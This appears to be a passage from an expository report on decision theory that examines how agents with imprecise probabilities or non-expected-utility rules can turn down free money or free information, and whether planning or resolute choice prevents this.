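Both rules allow an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets, even if it looks ahead. Suppose the agent expects to decide on Bet B by tossing a coin, whatever it does about Bet A. Under the 80% function, accepting A is worth $0 on average, because the agent is equally likely to end up with both bets, which pay a sure $5, or with A alone, which is worth −$5. Refusing A is worth $5, because the agent is equally likely to end up with B alone, which is worth $10, or with nothing. So the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B too, because B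 is a bad bet under the 10% function. Chandler proves the same point using two extreme functions, one that gives H a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0.

Elga reports that Levi accepted this consequence. Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability function for both choices, and thought such an obligation would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Seidenfeld was similarly unmoved by a definition attributed to General George Marshall, on which a coward is someone who won't take either side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2, and replied that "cowards may be rational".

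A permissive rule alone doesn't give us an agent that refuses free money. Two agents with the same opinions could both obey Levi's condition, even if one takes the $5 and the other ends up with nothing. We have to add a way of settling the choices that the rule leaves open. Under the inertia rule, the agent always keeps what it has, and in Elga's case both of its refusals satisfy Levi's condition. Mahtani allows for agents like this, whose choices are arbitrary but stable, and gives the opposite example of an agent that always accepts a bet when its evidence and preferences don't settle the matter.

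### Repairing the agent's beliefs

Elga considers several ways to prevent the double refusal while allowing a range of probabilities. The simplest is to judge every bet by the midpoint of the range. For a range from 10% to 80%, the midpoint is 45%. At that probability, Bet A is worth $3.75 and Bet B is worth $1.25, so the agent accepts both.

But the midpoint agent must also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. It is odd that the evidence about the stranger's bag should support an exact price if it is too thin to support an exact probability. The errata add that the philosopher Sarah Moss found a further problem, which is that a midpoint agent's bets may not match those of any rational agent with exact probabilities.

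Another repair has the agent narrow its range of probabilities to fit its choices. When it refuses A, it discards every probability below 60%. Bet B is then worth between $5 and $10, so the agent accepts it. Elga objects that choices aren't evidence. Suppose your opinion about rain is vague enough that you could sensibly wear either an uncomfortable poncho or a suede jacket. If you narrowed your range to fit your choice, putting on the poncho would make you confident of rain, even though you know your clothes have no connection with the weather.

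Mahtani adds an example about time. At ten o'clock, a bookmaker sells you a ticket for 51 cents that pays $1 if H is true. The betting slips blow away, so the bookmaker cancels the bet, and at five past ten offers you the same ticket for 50 cents. Someone with a vague opinion might decline, but someone who had narrowed their range of probabilities for H after the first purchase would have to buy it.

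Moss gives the best reply in defence of something like narrowing. On Moss's view, an agent can identify with one probability in its range and act on it while its opinion still covers the whole range. This is like siding with one value in a moral dilemma without deciding that the other was mistaken. An agent that refuses A while identifying with 70% will then take B, without having to pretend that it has learned anything about H.

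Moss also argues that someone who changes their mind between two such bets may refuse both without being irrational. Mahtani finds this persuasive when a long time passes or the decision takes mental effort. Neither condition holds in Elga's case, where the second offer follows immediately and the claim doesn't merit much thought. The inertia agent doesn't change its mind either, so Moss's defence doesn't apply to it.

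### Sally's two situations

The remaining repairs don't change the agent's beliefs. The agent could plan to take B if it refuses A, and then keep to the plan. Or we could judge its choices as a sequence, so that refusing one bet is acceptable but refusing both is not.

Elga objects to both using the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very vague opinion about rain. Sally might refuse Bet A and then be offered Bet B, or she might be offered only Bet B. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both cases, and so are the financial consequences of accepting or refusing B. Since nothing she cares about differs, rationality can't require her to accept B in the first case and leave her free to refuse it in the second.

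Sally might care that she would be breaking a plan. If breaking plans upsets her, she cares about something besides money. If it doesn't, Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans is no better justified than a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers disagree and hold that rational people should sometimes carry out their plans even when this doesn't serve their desires at the time.

Sally doesn't care about her plans, but she doesn't prefer refusing B to accepting it either, so she gives up nothing she prefers by following the plan. Elga may be right that she has no duty to follow it, but an agent that usually keeps its plans would take B and avoid ending up with nothing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that without them an agent with a range of probabilities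 can make reasonable sequences of choices.

Mahtani reports Jonathan Weisberg's suspicion that Elga sometimes treats the two answers as one action and sometimes as two. A proponent of judging whole sequences could use this. Refusing both bets looks foolish when we think of it as one act of turning away $5. When we think of B as a separate decision, Sally seems obviously free to refuse it, but then it is less clear that refusing both is a mistake.

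Mahtani thinks that planning and judging whole sequences are still the most promising repairs, because they fit how people behave. Someone with a vague opinion may buy a ticket at ten o'clock and refuse it five minutes later, but almost nobody would refuse both of Elga's bets. Both repairs can explain this difference if only some series of choices count as a sequence or call for a plan. They still have to answer the Sally objection. But Elga's view has a problem too. If rational people always have exact probabilities that fix their bets, nearly everyone is irrational nearly all the time.

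Susanna Rinard replies by treating a range of probabilities like a vague word. If an action is forbidden according to every probability function in the range, it is definitely forbidden. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the agent may do it. For an agent with a range from 10% to 80%, it is indeterminate whether refusing A is a mistake, and likewise for B. But at least one of the refusals is a mistake according to every function, so an agent that refuses both has definitely made a mistake. This gives the verdict Elga wants on the pair without requiring exact probabilities. It doesn't determine what the agent should do at either offer, so we would need a further rule to predict the agent's choices.

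### A rule for agents with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley, arguing against the claim that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, proposed a policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, has turned down X, and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy requires it to choose Z. That would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both, and an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have turned down X.

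The policy prevents the double refusal in Elga's case if we count the sure $5 as something the agent turned down when it refused A. The agent prefers $5 to nothing under every probability function, so the policy forbids choosing nothing when B is offered, and the agent must take B. If we count only Bet A as turned down, the policy has no effect, because the agent has no preference between A alone and nothing. The broader reading seems closer to the policy's purpose, since refusing A removed the only way to get the $5.

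Suppose the inertia agent adopts the policy on this reading and otherwise keeps its old rule. It now foresees that accepting A leads to A alone and refusing A leads to B alone. Neither option is better than the other under every function, so it refuses A and then has to take B. It no longer turns down free money, because B alone pays $15 if H is true. But it doesn't collect the sure $5 either, and it loses $10 if H is false.

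The refusal returns if the trader offers Bet B only to agents that have accepted Bet A, and announces this in advance. The inertia agent knows that it would not add B to A, so it refuses A for the same reason as before. It then faces no second choice, so a policy about options it has already turned down has no effect. An expected-utility agent still accepts A, because the earlier proof relied only on what happens after the agent accepts.

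Thornley describes a simpler case of this kind when discussing John Wentworth's proposal that agents should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg can swap it for the wedding album, and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. An owner who follows Wentworth's proposal declines the album, because they don't prefer it to the egg, and so misses out on the extra dollar. This happens whatever they believe about uncertain events. Looking ahead wouldn't help, because they also don't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, and so would decline the second swap. As worded, Thornley's policy doesn't require them to make the first swap either, because they haven't yet turned anything down.

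## Money refused because it comes with information

The maxmin agent took both of Elga's bets because it could foresee its own choices. When a payment comes with information, the same foresight can make the agent turn the payment down. An expected-utility agent has no reason to avoid free information, but agents that choose by other rules sometimes do, and they will give up money to stay uninformed.

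### Why expected-utility agents accept free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof about an agent that must choose between options and can first learn the answer to a question for free. If the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, it expects to do at least as well by hearing the answer first as by choosing straight away.

The agent that gave rain a 70% chance, for example, would take Bet B without a forecast and gain $7.50 on average. Seeing the forecast first would raise its average gain to $8.33, because it would skip the bet after a dry forecast.

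To prove the general result, write P(h, e) for the probability that hypothesis h is true and the answer is e, and u(a, h) for the utility of option a if h is true. The two ways of proceeding are worth:

Choosing first: maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e)u(a, h)

Hearing first: Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e)u(a, h)

An agent that chooses before hearing the answer has to pick a single option to cover every possible answer. An agent that hears the answer first can pick the best option for each one. It can't do worse, since it could still pick the same option every time, and it does strictly better unless some single option is among the best whatever the answer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state of the country, and so does at least as well as one that must use the same regime everywhere.

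Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Savage gave an independent proof in 1954. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, as Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

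Now suppose someone offers the agent $5 to hear the answer. It could take the money, ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, which would leave it $5 richer in every state. An expected-utility agent will depart from that plan only if it expects to do even better. So if it likes money, it will accept the $5, whatever its beliefs or attitude to risk. A single refusal is enough to rule out such an agent, whereas with the tickets on Ellsberg's urn we had to look at several prices together.

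### When the theorem fails

Hearing the answer must not use up the agent's money, time or anything else it values, or change the facts that its options depend on. The agent must also know that it will update by Bayes' rule, keep the same utilities, and choose accordingly. The answer doesn't have to be reliable, because an agent that distrusts the source can give the answer little or no weight. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that makes something more or less probable without settling whether it is true.

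Ahmed and Salow point out a less obvious condition, that the possible answers must not overlap. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at the clock can tell the hand's position only to within one on either side. Before looking, the agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. It gives odd and even a 50% chance each, so it wants neither ticket.

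If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even and buys the losing ticket. If the position is even, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd and again buys the losing ticket. The agent can work out in advance that looking will cost it 60 cents, so it prefers not to look.

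If we add a payment to this case and offer the agent 10 cents to look, it should refuse, because it expects to end up 50 cents worse off. Yet if it took the 10 cents and bought no ticket, it would be 10 cents richer wherever the hand points. So if Ahmed and Salow are right about the clock, even an agent with one utility function and one probability function can turn down free money when it can't tell exactly what it has learned. They admit that this description of the evidence is controversial. To avoid this problem, in the examples below the agent will hear a plain yes or no and know which it heard.

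### A coin and an unknown event

Suppose a maxmin agent, whose utility is its number of dollars, holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin landed heads. It hasn't seen the coin. It can keep the ticket or swap it for a sure $40.

The agent also knows very little about whether it rained yesterday in a distant town. Its probabilities for rain range from 10% to 90%, and all its probability functions treat the rain as independent of the coin. Someone offers to pay the agent $5 to hear, before it decides about the swap, whether the coin and the rain match. They match if the coin landed heads and it rained, or if the coin landed tails and it didn't rain.

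If the coin and the weather match, meaning heads with rain or tails with dry weather, then heads is now as likely as rain. If they don't match, heads is as likely as dry weather.

| Probability of rain | Heads before the answer | Heads if they match | Heads if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Before it hears the answer, the agent values the ticket at $50, because all its probability functions agree about the coin. After either answer, one of those functions gives heads a probability of only 10%, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to $10 and the agent would then swap it for $40. The agent can foresee this, and compares what it will get if it hears the answer with what it will get if it doesn't.

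| Plan | Heads | Tails | Worst-case value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the $5 and keep the ticket | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Accept the $5 and swap | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Accept the $5 and keep the ticket | $105 | $5 | $55 |

The agent would like to follow the last plan, but knows it would swap once it heard the answer. Its real choice is therefore between $50 and $45, so it refuses the payment. It ends up with $5 less in every state than if it had accepted the money and kept the ticket.

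This example is new here, but we have already seen that maxmin agents sometimes pay to avoid information. Elga credits Seidenfeld with first showing this, in 2004, and Yoaav Isaacs with a very simple case. If our agent were about to hear the answer for free, it too would pay almost $10 to avoid hearing it.

If the agent acted on a single probability function from its set throughout, it would accept the $5, whichever function that was. With rain at 10%, for example, it would swap the ticket if the coin and the rain matched and keep it if they differed, for an average of $70 including the payment. With rain at 50%, it would keep the ticket either way and average $55. Good's proof fails for the maxmin agent because that agent judges the ticket by the 10% function after one answer and by the 90% function after the other.

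The inertia agent, which refused both of Elga's bets, accepts this offer. After either answer, its ticket is worth between $10 and $90, so a sure $40 is better under some of its probability functions but not all. The agent therefore keeps the ticket and ends up $5 richer. So the two rules fail on different problems, even for agents with the same beliefs.

As with Elga's bets, someone could deny that the $5 was ever available, because the agent knew it wouldn't keep the ticket. The objection is stronger here because the maxmin agent will want to swap after hearing the answer, whereas the inertia agent had no preference against the step that would have secured the money. Still, the only obstacle is the maxmin agent's own later preference, and a resolute agent with the same beliefs would take the $5 and keep the ticket.

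### Opinions that widen with evidence

The agent started with an exact probability for heads and knew that either answer would replace it with a wide range. This is an example of dilation, which *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes as a uniform loss of precision from conditioning on evidence. The paper notes that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result.

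It seems strange that hearing something true should leave the agent less informed about a fair coin, especially when the agent knows beforehand that this will happen. In 2009 the philosopher Roger White used a case of dilation to argue against representing opinions by sets of probability functions. He objected, among other things, that the agent can foresee a change of opinion without adopting the new opinion now. Some philosophers consider this a decisive objection to the approach.

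But it's hard to see what else the agent should think after the announcement. Once it knows that the coin and the rain match, it knows that a ticket on heads pays exactly when a ticket on rain does. An agent that ignored the announcement would still value the heads ticket at $50 and the rain ticket at $10, even though it knew that both would pay the same amount. The agent also learns nothing about whether it rained, because a match has a 50% chance whatever the weather. Its opinion about the rain therefore stays as imprecise as it was, and its opinion about the coin has to become equally imprecise.

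In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories available. They stress that this result depends on how one thinks agents with such beliefs should handle a series of choices.

### The same refusal with known chances

Agents can refuse money for the same reason even when they know all the probabilities. One example, also new in this report, is an agent that follows Quiggin's rank-dependent rule, with each probability weighted by its square and utility equal to dollars.

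The agent holds a ticket whose payout depends on a fair coin toss. On tails, the ticket pays $100. On heads, it has an 80% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. The agent can trade the ticket for a sure $70 if the coin lands heads, but it must say before the toss whether it will.

Keeping the ticket gives the agent a 90% chance of $100, while swapping on heads guarantees it $70 with an even chance of $30 more:

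Keep the ticket: 0.9² × 100 = 81

Swap on heads: 70 + 0.5² × 30 = 77.5

It therefore plans to keep the ticket. Then someone offers it $2 to see the coin before deciding. If it sees heads, its ticket has only an 80% chance of paying, which is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64, so it will take the $70 instead. Accepting the offer therefore leads to $72 on heads and $102 on tails:

72 + 0.5² × 30 = 79.5

This is less than 81, so the agent declines the $2. If it had accepted and kept the ticket, it would have been $2 richer in every state. It would also turn down any other payment below $3.50.

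The agent here violates the independence axiom. It prefers a sure $70 to an 80% chance of $100. But if a coin flip pays $100 on heads and gives it one of these options on tails, it prefers to have the 80% chance on tails. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that any such reversal produces a case of avoiding information. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. Before it chooses between the mixtures, it is offered the chance to learn whether it will get Z regardless of its choice. If it learns that it won't, it will choose X. Accepting the information therefore leaves it with the mixture of X and Z, which it likes less, so it would rather not know.

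An agent that never declines free information must therefore satisfy independence, at least if it can compare all lotteries and meets the other axioms. In *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, Sobel (1989) called the argument ingenious but stressed that it applies to a setting where every probability distribution over the prizes is a lottery and all lotteries are comparable. The argument does not cover agents with gaps in their preferences, such as the inertia agent.

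An agent that refuses information will also refuse money if the information comes with a payment too small to change its mind. That payment can be surprisingly large. Consider the pessimist with w(p) = p³, who preferred Allais's sure million (A) to gamble B. If it learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, it will switch to B, which now offers a 10/11 chance of five million. If any other ticket wins, both options pay a million. Learning which group contains the winning ticket before choosing is therefore equivalent to taking B, which scores 0.974 million against 1 million for A. The pessimist would turn down €25,000 offered with the information and collect a sure €1,000,000, when it could have accepted, chosen A and had a sure €1,025,000.

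*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives Lara Buchak's explanation of why such an agent might reasonably avoid evidence. Evidence that could change your choice nearly always carries some risk that you'll do worse than you would have without it. For an expected-utility agent, the chance of doing better always outweighs this risk, but for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it may not. In our example, an agent that sees heads and swaps usually gives up a ticket that would have paid $100.

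Buchak suggested in 2010 that avoiding the evidence might still be a mistake in another sense, because it leaves the agent with less accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this doesn't follow, because if an agent may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes when it cares about money, it may also do so when it cares about accuracy. Avoiding evidence can then sometimes be a commendable way to pursue the truth.

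### Elga and Gustafsson's argument

The coin and rain example uses the maxmin rule, a particular range of probabilities and a particular way of updating them. Elga and Gustafsson need none of these in their January 2026 paper, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*. They describe the agent only by its preferences, which they assume are complete and transitive before and after it learns something. Its preferences over outcomes never change. The agent knows all this about itself, and it knows what offers it will face.

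The agent is sensitive to ambiguity if, for some pair of claims, it would rather bet on the one with clearer chances than on the other, and would also rather bet against the clearer one than against the other. In our example, it prefers a ticket on heads to one on rain, and a ticket on tails to one on dry weather. The argument also covers agents that like ambiguity, since we can swap the two claims.

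Elga and Gustafsson also assume a principle they call Learning Elimination, under which an agent that has learned something compares bets only by what they pay in the states that are still possible. For instance, someone who has learned that a lottery number is 5 or 18 should ignore what the tickets would have paid on any other number. The principle doesn't apply when the agent learns something it had treated as negligible, but they prove that an ambiguity-sensitive agent can't treat a match or a mismatch as negligible.

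Now let the agent learn whether the coin and the rain match.

If the coin and the weather match, a ticket on heads pays the same as a ticket on rain, and a ticket on tails pays the same as one on dry weather. By Learning Elimination, the agent must now be indifferent within each pair, so it loses both of its original preferences.

If they differ, a ticket on heads pays the same as one on dry weather, and a ticket on rain pays the same as one on tails. If the agent now likes rain at least as much as heads, its preference for heads over rain survives neither answer. If it still prefers heads to rain, it must also prefer dry weather to tails, because those tickets pay the same as heads and rain respectively, so its preference for tails over dry weather survives neither answer.

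So the agent has at least one preference that it knows it will lose, whatever it hears. Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal, although the agent may only become indifferent. To turn the reversal into a money pump, they assume that the agent always dislikes a penalty, and that if it prefers one bet to another, a small enough penalty won't change that preference.

For example, suppose the maxmin agent holds the heads ticket and owes $1 on it. It is about to hear whether the coin and the rain match, and it may then exchange the ticket and the debt for a rain ticket with no debt. After either answer, both tickets have a worst-case value of $10, but the debt reduces the heads ticket's value to $9, so the agent will make the exchange. It can avoid hearing the answer only by letting its debt rise to $30.

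By the agent's current estimate, hearing the information leads to a rain ticket worth $10, while taking on the larger debt leaves it with a heads ticket worth $50 − $30 = $20 after the debt, so it accepts the larger debt. If it had turned down both offers, it would still have the heads ticket and owe $1.

The agent's choice doesn't depend on how much it owes at the start. If it starts with a $30 debt, the same problem becomes an offer to cancel $29 of that debt if it agrees to hear the answer, and the agent refuses. The money pump therefore also shows the agent turning down free money.

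The argument requires the agent to be a sophisticated chooser, but with less foresight than usual. Critics of reasoning backwards from the last choice object that it requires an agent to trust itself to be rational even after it has done something irrational. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent will choose rationally if its earlier choices were rational. If hearing the answer were rational, the agent would then make the exchange and end up with the rain ticket. But it would rather have the heads ticket with the larger debt, so hearing the answer isn't rational.

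A different series of offers makes an agent lose money if it ignores its future choices. The agent starts with a rain ticket and a dollar, together worth $11, and exchanges them for a heads ticket with a $1 debt, together worth $49. After either answer, it exchanges the heads ticket and the debt for a rain ticket alone, so it has lost a dollar.

Several earlier results suggested the same conclusion. Seidenfeld proved in 1988 that ambiguity-averse agents with complete preferences are open to this kind of loss, given some further conditions and a stronger form of backward reasoning. White's case of dilation used the same kind of announcement, linking a claim whose chances are known to one whose chances are not. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2009 that an ambiguity-averse agent can choose a dominated plan if it doesn't anticipate its own change of mind, but they thought that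 a sophisticated agent, which does anticipate it, would avoid the problem. Elga and Gustafsson's argument shows that anticipating the change does not always prevent the loss.

Ellsberg claimed that ambiguity-averse behaviour doesn't amount to "throwing away utility", and Elga and Gustafsson reply that under very general conditions it does. They add that a full argument against ambiguity aversion would have to show that some other agents are safe from such losses. They also answer those who doubt that being exploitable is irrational. Their argument doesn't apply to agents that use ambiguity only to break exact ties, because any penalty, however small, outweighs such a preference. But those agents aren't examples of non-expected-utility maximisers that turn down free money, since their choices match those of some expected-utility agent.

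### What an expected-utility explanation would have to assume

Good's theorem rules out the usual explanations based on beliefs and caution. The cautious agent from the urn example, with utility −e^(−0.1m), values the coin ticket at about $7. It would swap the ticket for $40 without hearing any information, so it accepts the $5 and ends up with $45. An agent that doesn't mind risk, and thinks rain is as likely as not, accepts the $5 and keeps the ticket.

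An expected-utility agent that doubted the announcement could still take the money and ignore what it was told, so doubt doesn't explain the refusal either. To refuse, it would have to suspect the payer of something worse, such as a hidden charge. We could test for such suspicion by having the same person offer $5 for listening to something irrelevant to the coin, like the weather in some unrelated town. The suspicious agent should refuse again, while the maxmin agent should accept.

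A third possibility is that the agent expects the answer to change its tastes. Someone who is calm about risk today might know that any news about the coin will make them nervous and lead them to sell the ticket for whatever they can get. They might sensibly refuse $5 that comes with such news. But this person has one utility function before the news and another after it, so they aren't an expected-utility agent in the sense used here. Wakker excludes these cases by assuming that information changes only what the agent knows. He concedes that his argument may then look circular, since one could blame every violation of independence on a breach of that assumption.

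The remaining way to explain the refusal as expected-utility maximisation is to redescribe the outcomes. People sometimes avoid information because they fear bad news or don't want responsibility, and Wakker would include these reasons in the description of the outcomes. An expected-utility agent that disliked hearing the answer as much as losing $10 would refuse the $5. We can test this explanation by varying the sum for which our maxmin agent may swap its ticket and seeing what it turns down.

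| Sure sum it may swap for | Payments the maxmin agent turns down |
|---|---|
| No swap, or less than $10 | None |
| $11 | Anything below $39 |
| $40 | Anything below $10 |
| $50 or more | None |

If the agent simply disliked hearing the answer, the swap wouldn't change how much it disliked it. To explain its choices by this dislike, we would have to say that hearing the answer is as bad as losing $39 when the agent could sell its ticket for $11, and not bad at all when it can't sell. We can write down such a utility function, but only by first working out the agent's choices from the maxmin rule.

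A more natural proposal is that the agent has the dislike of unknown odds mentioned earlier. To match the agent's valuation after the answer, this dislike would have to be as bad as losing $40, reducing the ticket's value from $50 to $10. An expected-utility agent with this dislike would refuse the $5, because hearing the answer would make its ticket worth less to it. But it would also refuse if there were no swap, since it would still hold the less valuable ticket. The maxmin agent accepts in that case, because before it hears the answer it values the ticket and the $5 together at $55. So we would have to say that unknown odds bother the agent when it decides about the swap, but not when it looks ahead to holding the ticket.

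For the rank-dependent agent, the obvious candidate is disappointment. Suppose that getting nothing after having a chance p of winning $100 is as bad as losing 100p dollars. The expected utility of the gamble is then

p × 100 − (1 − p) × 100p = 100p²,

which is exactly how the rank-dependent agent values it. This is a believable feeling, since people are more disappointed when they had a better chance of winning.

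The agent's refusal of the $2 can be explained only if it also expects to be disappointed when it gets $72 on heads after having an even chance of $102. Multiplying the $30 shortfall by one half gives a disappointment of $15, so the $72 counts for only $57. The average of $57 and $102 is $79.50, as required.

But the agent would also have to take this disappointment into account after the coin lands heads. Swapping would then be worth $57 to it. If it accepted the $2 intending to keep its ticket, it would start with a 90% chance of ending up with $102, so ending up with $2 would bring a disappointment of $90. Keeping the ticket on heads would therefore be worth 0.8 × 102 − 0.2 × 88 = $64. Since this is more than $57, the agent would keep the ticket and, foreseeing this, accept the $2. Disappointment explains the refusal only if the agent counts it before the toss but not after.

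Richard Pettigrew argues that re-description allows expected utility theory to capture the preferences of agents of this kind, while Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that it doesn't. Capturing the agent's ranking of gambles at one moment would not fully explain why it turned down the $2. What the agent counts as a disappointment would also have to change when it sees the coin, and then it would no longer be maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

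## Whether the refusal survives planning and commitment

The agents that refused $5 and $2 did so to stay uninformed, because each expected to give up a good ticket once it heard the news. Each would have taken the payment if it could have relied on itself to keep the ticket. The refusal might therefore come from the agent's preferences, or only from the way it carries out plans. We can find out which by holding an agent's preferences fixed and changing how it plans.

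### Two properties that together imply independence

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) studied agents that move through decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or learns how something turned out. He required an agent's behaviour to be consistent from one part of a tree to another, and to depend only on the available consequences, not on the tree's shape. He proved that such an agent satisfies the independence axiom and a version of the sure-thing principle. If its behaviour is also continuous, it must maximise expected utility.

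*On The Independence Axiom* restates the requirement as two properties. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out whatever plan it judged best at the start. It is consequentialist, in a sense unrelated to the moral theory, if its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen.

The two imply independence because they rule out the reversal that Wakker linked to avoiding information, in which an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. Suppose that with probability p such an agent will get to choose between X and Y, and that otherwise it will get Z. Beforehand, its best plan is to choose Y, because that plan produces the mixture it prefers. But if it does get to choose, Z is no longer possible, and an agent that considers only what can still happen will choose X. An agent with these preferences therefore can't both follow its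 plan and ignore Z, as the two properties require.

The rank-dependent agent that refused $2 is in this position, because it planned to keep its ticket but would have swapped it after seeing heads.

The proof assumes that the agent values a plan exactly as it values the lottery that the plan produces. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, calls this a substantive assumption, though he adopts it himself. He says theorists of ambiguity must choose two of three things: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and complete freedom in how an agent may feel about unknown chances.

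An expected-utility agent is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. Myopic and sophisticated agents are consequentialist but not dynamically consistent. The myopic agent doesn't notice that it will abandon its plan, while the sophisticated one foresees this and settles for a plan it will carry out. A resolute agent is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed a compromise that restricts the agent's opinions. For the ticket on a coin toss, it would require the agent's set of probability functions to include every combination of the opinions it might have after the two possible answers. One combination gives heads a 10% chance after either answer, and therefore a 10% chance beforehand, so the agent no longer treats a fair coin as fair. It values its ticket at $10 from the start, so it no longer refuses free money. It takes the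 $5 and swaps the ticket for $40.

### Resolute agents take the money

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out his theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent compares whole plans before anything happens, picks the best one and carries it out without reconsidering.

A resolute agent whose rule satisfies monotonicity never carries out a plan if another available plan would leave it richer in every state, because the rule ranks the other plan higher. The maxmin agent takes the $5 and keeps its ticket. The inertia agent compares whole plans, and accepting both of Elga's bets is the only one that is better than doing nothing under every probability function, so it accepts both.

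| Agent and offer | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, $5 to hear about the coin | Takes it | Refuses | Takes it |
| Rank-dependent, $2 to see the coin | Takes it | Refuses | Takes it |
| Inertia, Elga's two bets | Refuses both | Refuses both | Takes both |
| Mean-variance, the free ticket | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the mean-variance agent's refusal doesn't depend on how it plans, because it faces a single choice and would rather not have the free ticket. The other agents refuse only if they follow a non-expected-utility rule and can't or won't commit themselves.

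The myopic agents don't do well even when they take the payment. The maxmin agent takes the $5 because it values its ticket and the cash together at $55, but it then swaps the ticket and ends up with $45. Beforehand, it would have preferred to refuse the payment and keep the ticket.

A resolute agent also escapes Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, because it can plan to exchange its heads ticket and debt for the rain ticket only if the coin and the rain match. That plan is worth $49.50 to it, compared with $20 for the larger debt.

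A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objected that giving up consequentialism means leaving money on the table, since the agent passes over an option that better satisfies its present preferences. The resolute maxmin agent refuses to sell for $40 a ticket that it would value at $10 if it started afresh now. But the $40 isn't free money, because the ticket may pay $100. If an offer paid more than the ticket in every remaining state, the agent's original plan would have included accepting it, provided that all its probability functions gave some chance of reaching that point.

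### Machina's mother

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina defended agents that let past risks affect their present choices. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, called Abbie and Ben in *Risk*, a textbook chapter on objections to expected utility. Like Fallenstein's parent with one car, the mother would rather toss a coin than pick a child.

No utilities for "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" can explain the mother's preference for a coin toss, because the toss has an expected utility halfway between them, which can't be higher than both. If the coin favoured Abbie and the mother considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. The same would happen after every toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. The mother in Machina's example instead gives it to Abbie, because Ben has had his chance.

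It is hard to call her irrational. But as with the car, fairness may be part of the outcome. If "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat", the mother prefers to hand it over and needs no resolve to do so.

The mother's case shows that something that can no longer happen may still be a good reason for a choice. It is less clear that this helps an agent that cares only about money. Ben's lost chance matters because Ben is still there and may feel cheated. When the maxmin agent learns that the coin and the rain match, nobody has a similar reason to complain if it gives up its ticket.

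### An agent that keeps a balance

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* uses the example of the mother to introduce a rule for updating on new information. Suppose an agent has a ticket that pays $9 on green if a coin lands heads and $9 on blue if it lands tails. The ticket is worth $3 under both of the agent's probability functions. If the coin lands heads, the ticket now pays only on green, so it is worth $4 under one function and $2 under the other. An ordinary maxmin agent would then value it at $2 and would prefer to toss the coin again.

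The poster's agent carries a balance that cancels the change. The poster calls it a "virtual interval" and "the ghost of a departed bet". The balance subtracts $1 from the value under the first function and adds $1 under the second, so the green ticket still counts as $3. If the agent tossed again, it would get a ticket worth $3 under both functions, which the balance would change to $2 and $4. The worst case would be $2, so the agent keeps the green ticket.

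The same rule makes the agent accept the $5. If it then hears that the coin and the rain match, its position, excluding the payment, is as follows.

| | Rain at 10% | Rain at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket after the answer | $10 | $90 |
| Balance | +$40 | −$40 |
| Keep the ticket | $50 | $50 |
| Swap it for $40 | $80 | $0 |

Swapping has a worst case of $0, so the agent keeps the ticket. If the coin and the rain differ, the columns change places and the agent still keeps the ticket. It can foresee that it will keep the ticket either way, so it takes the $5.

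The balance can greatly change the price at which an agent will sell. This agent will sell its ticket only for more than $90, while an agent with the same ticket and beliefs but no balance would sell for anything above $10.

The rule needs to cover planned trades as well as tickets the agent already holds. If the agent knew it could sell for $85 after either answer, its best plan would be to sell. But a balance based only on its current ticket would make it turn down the $85 when the time came.

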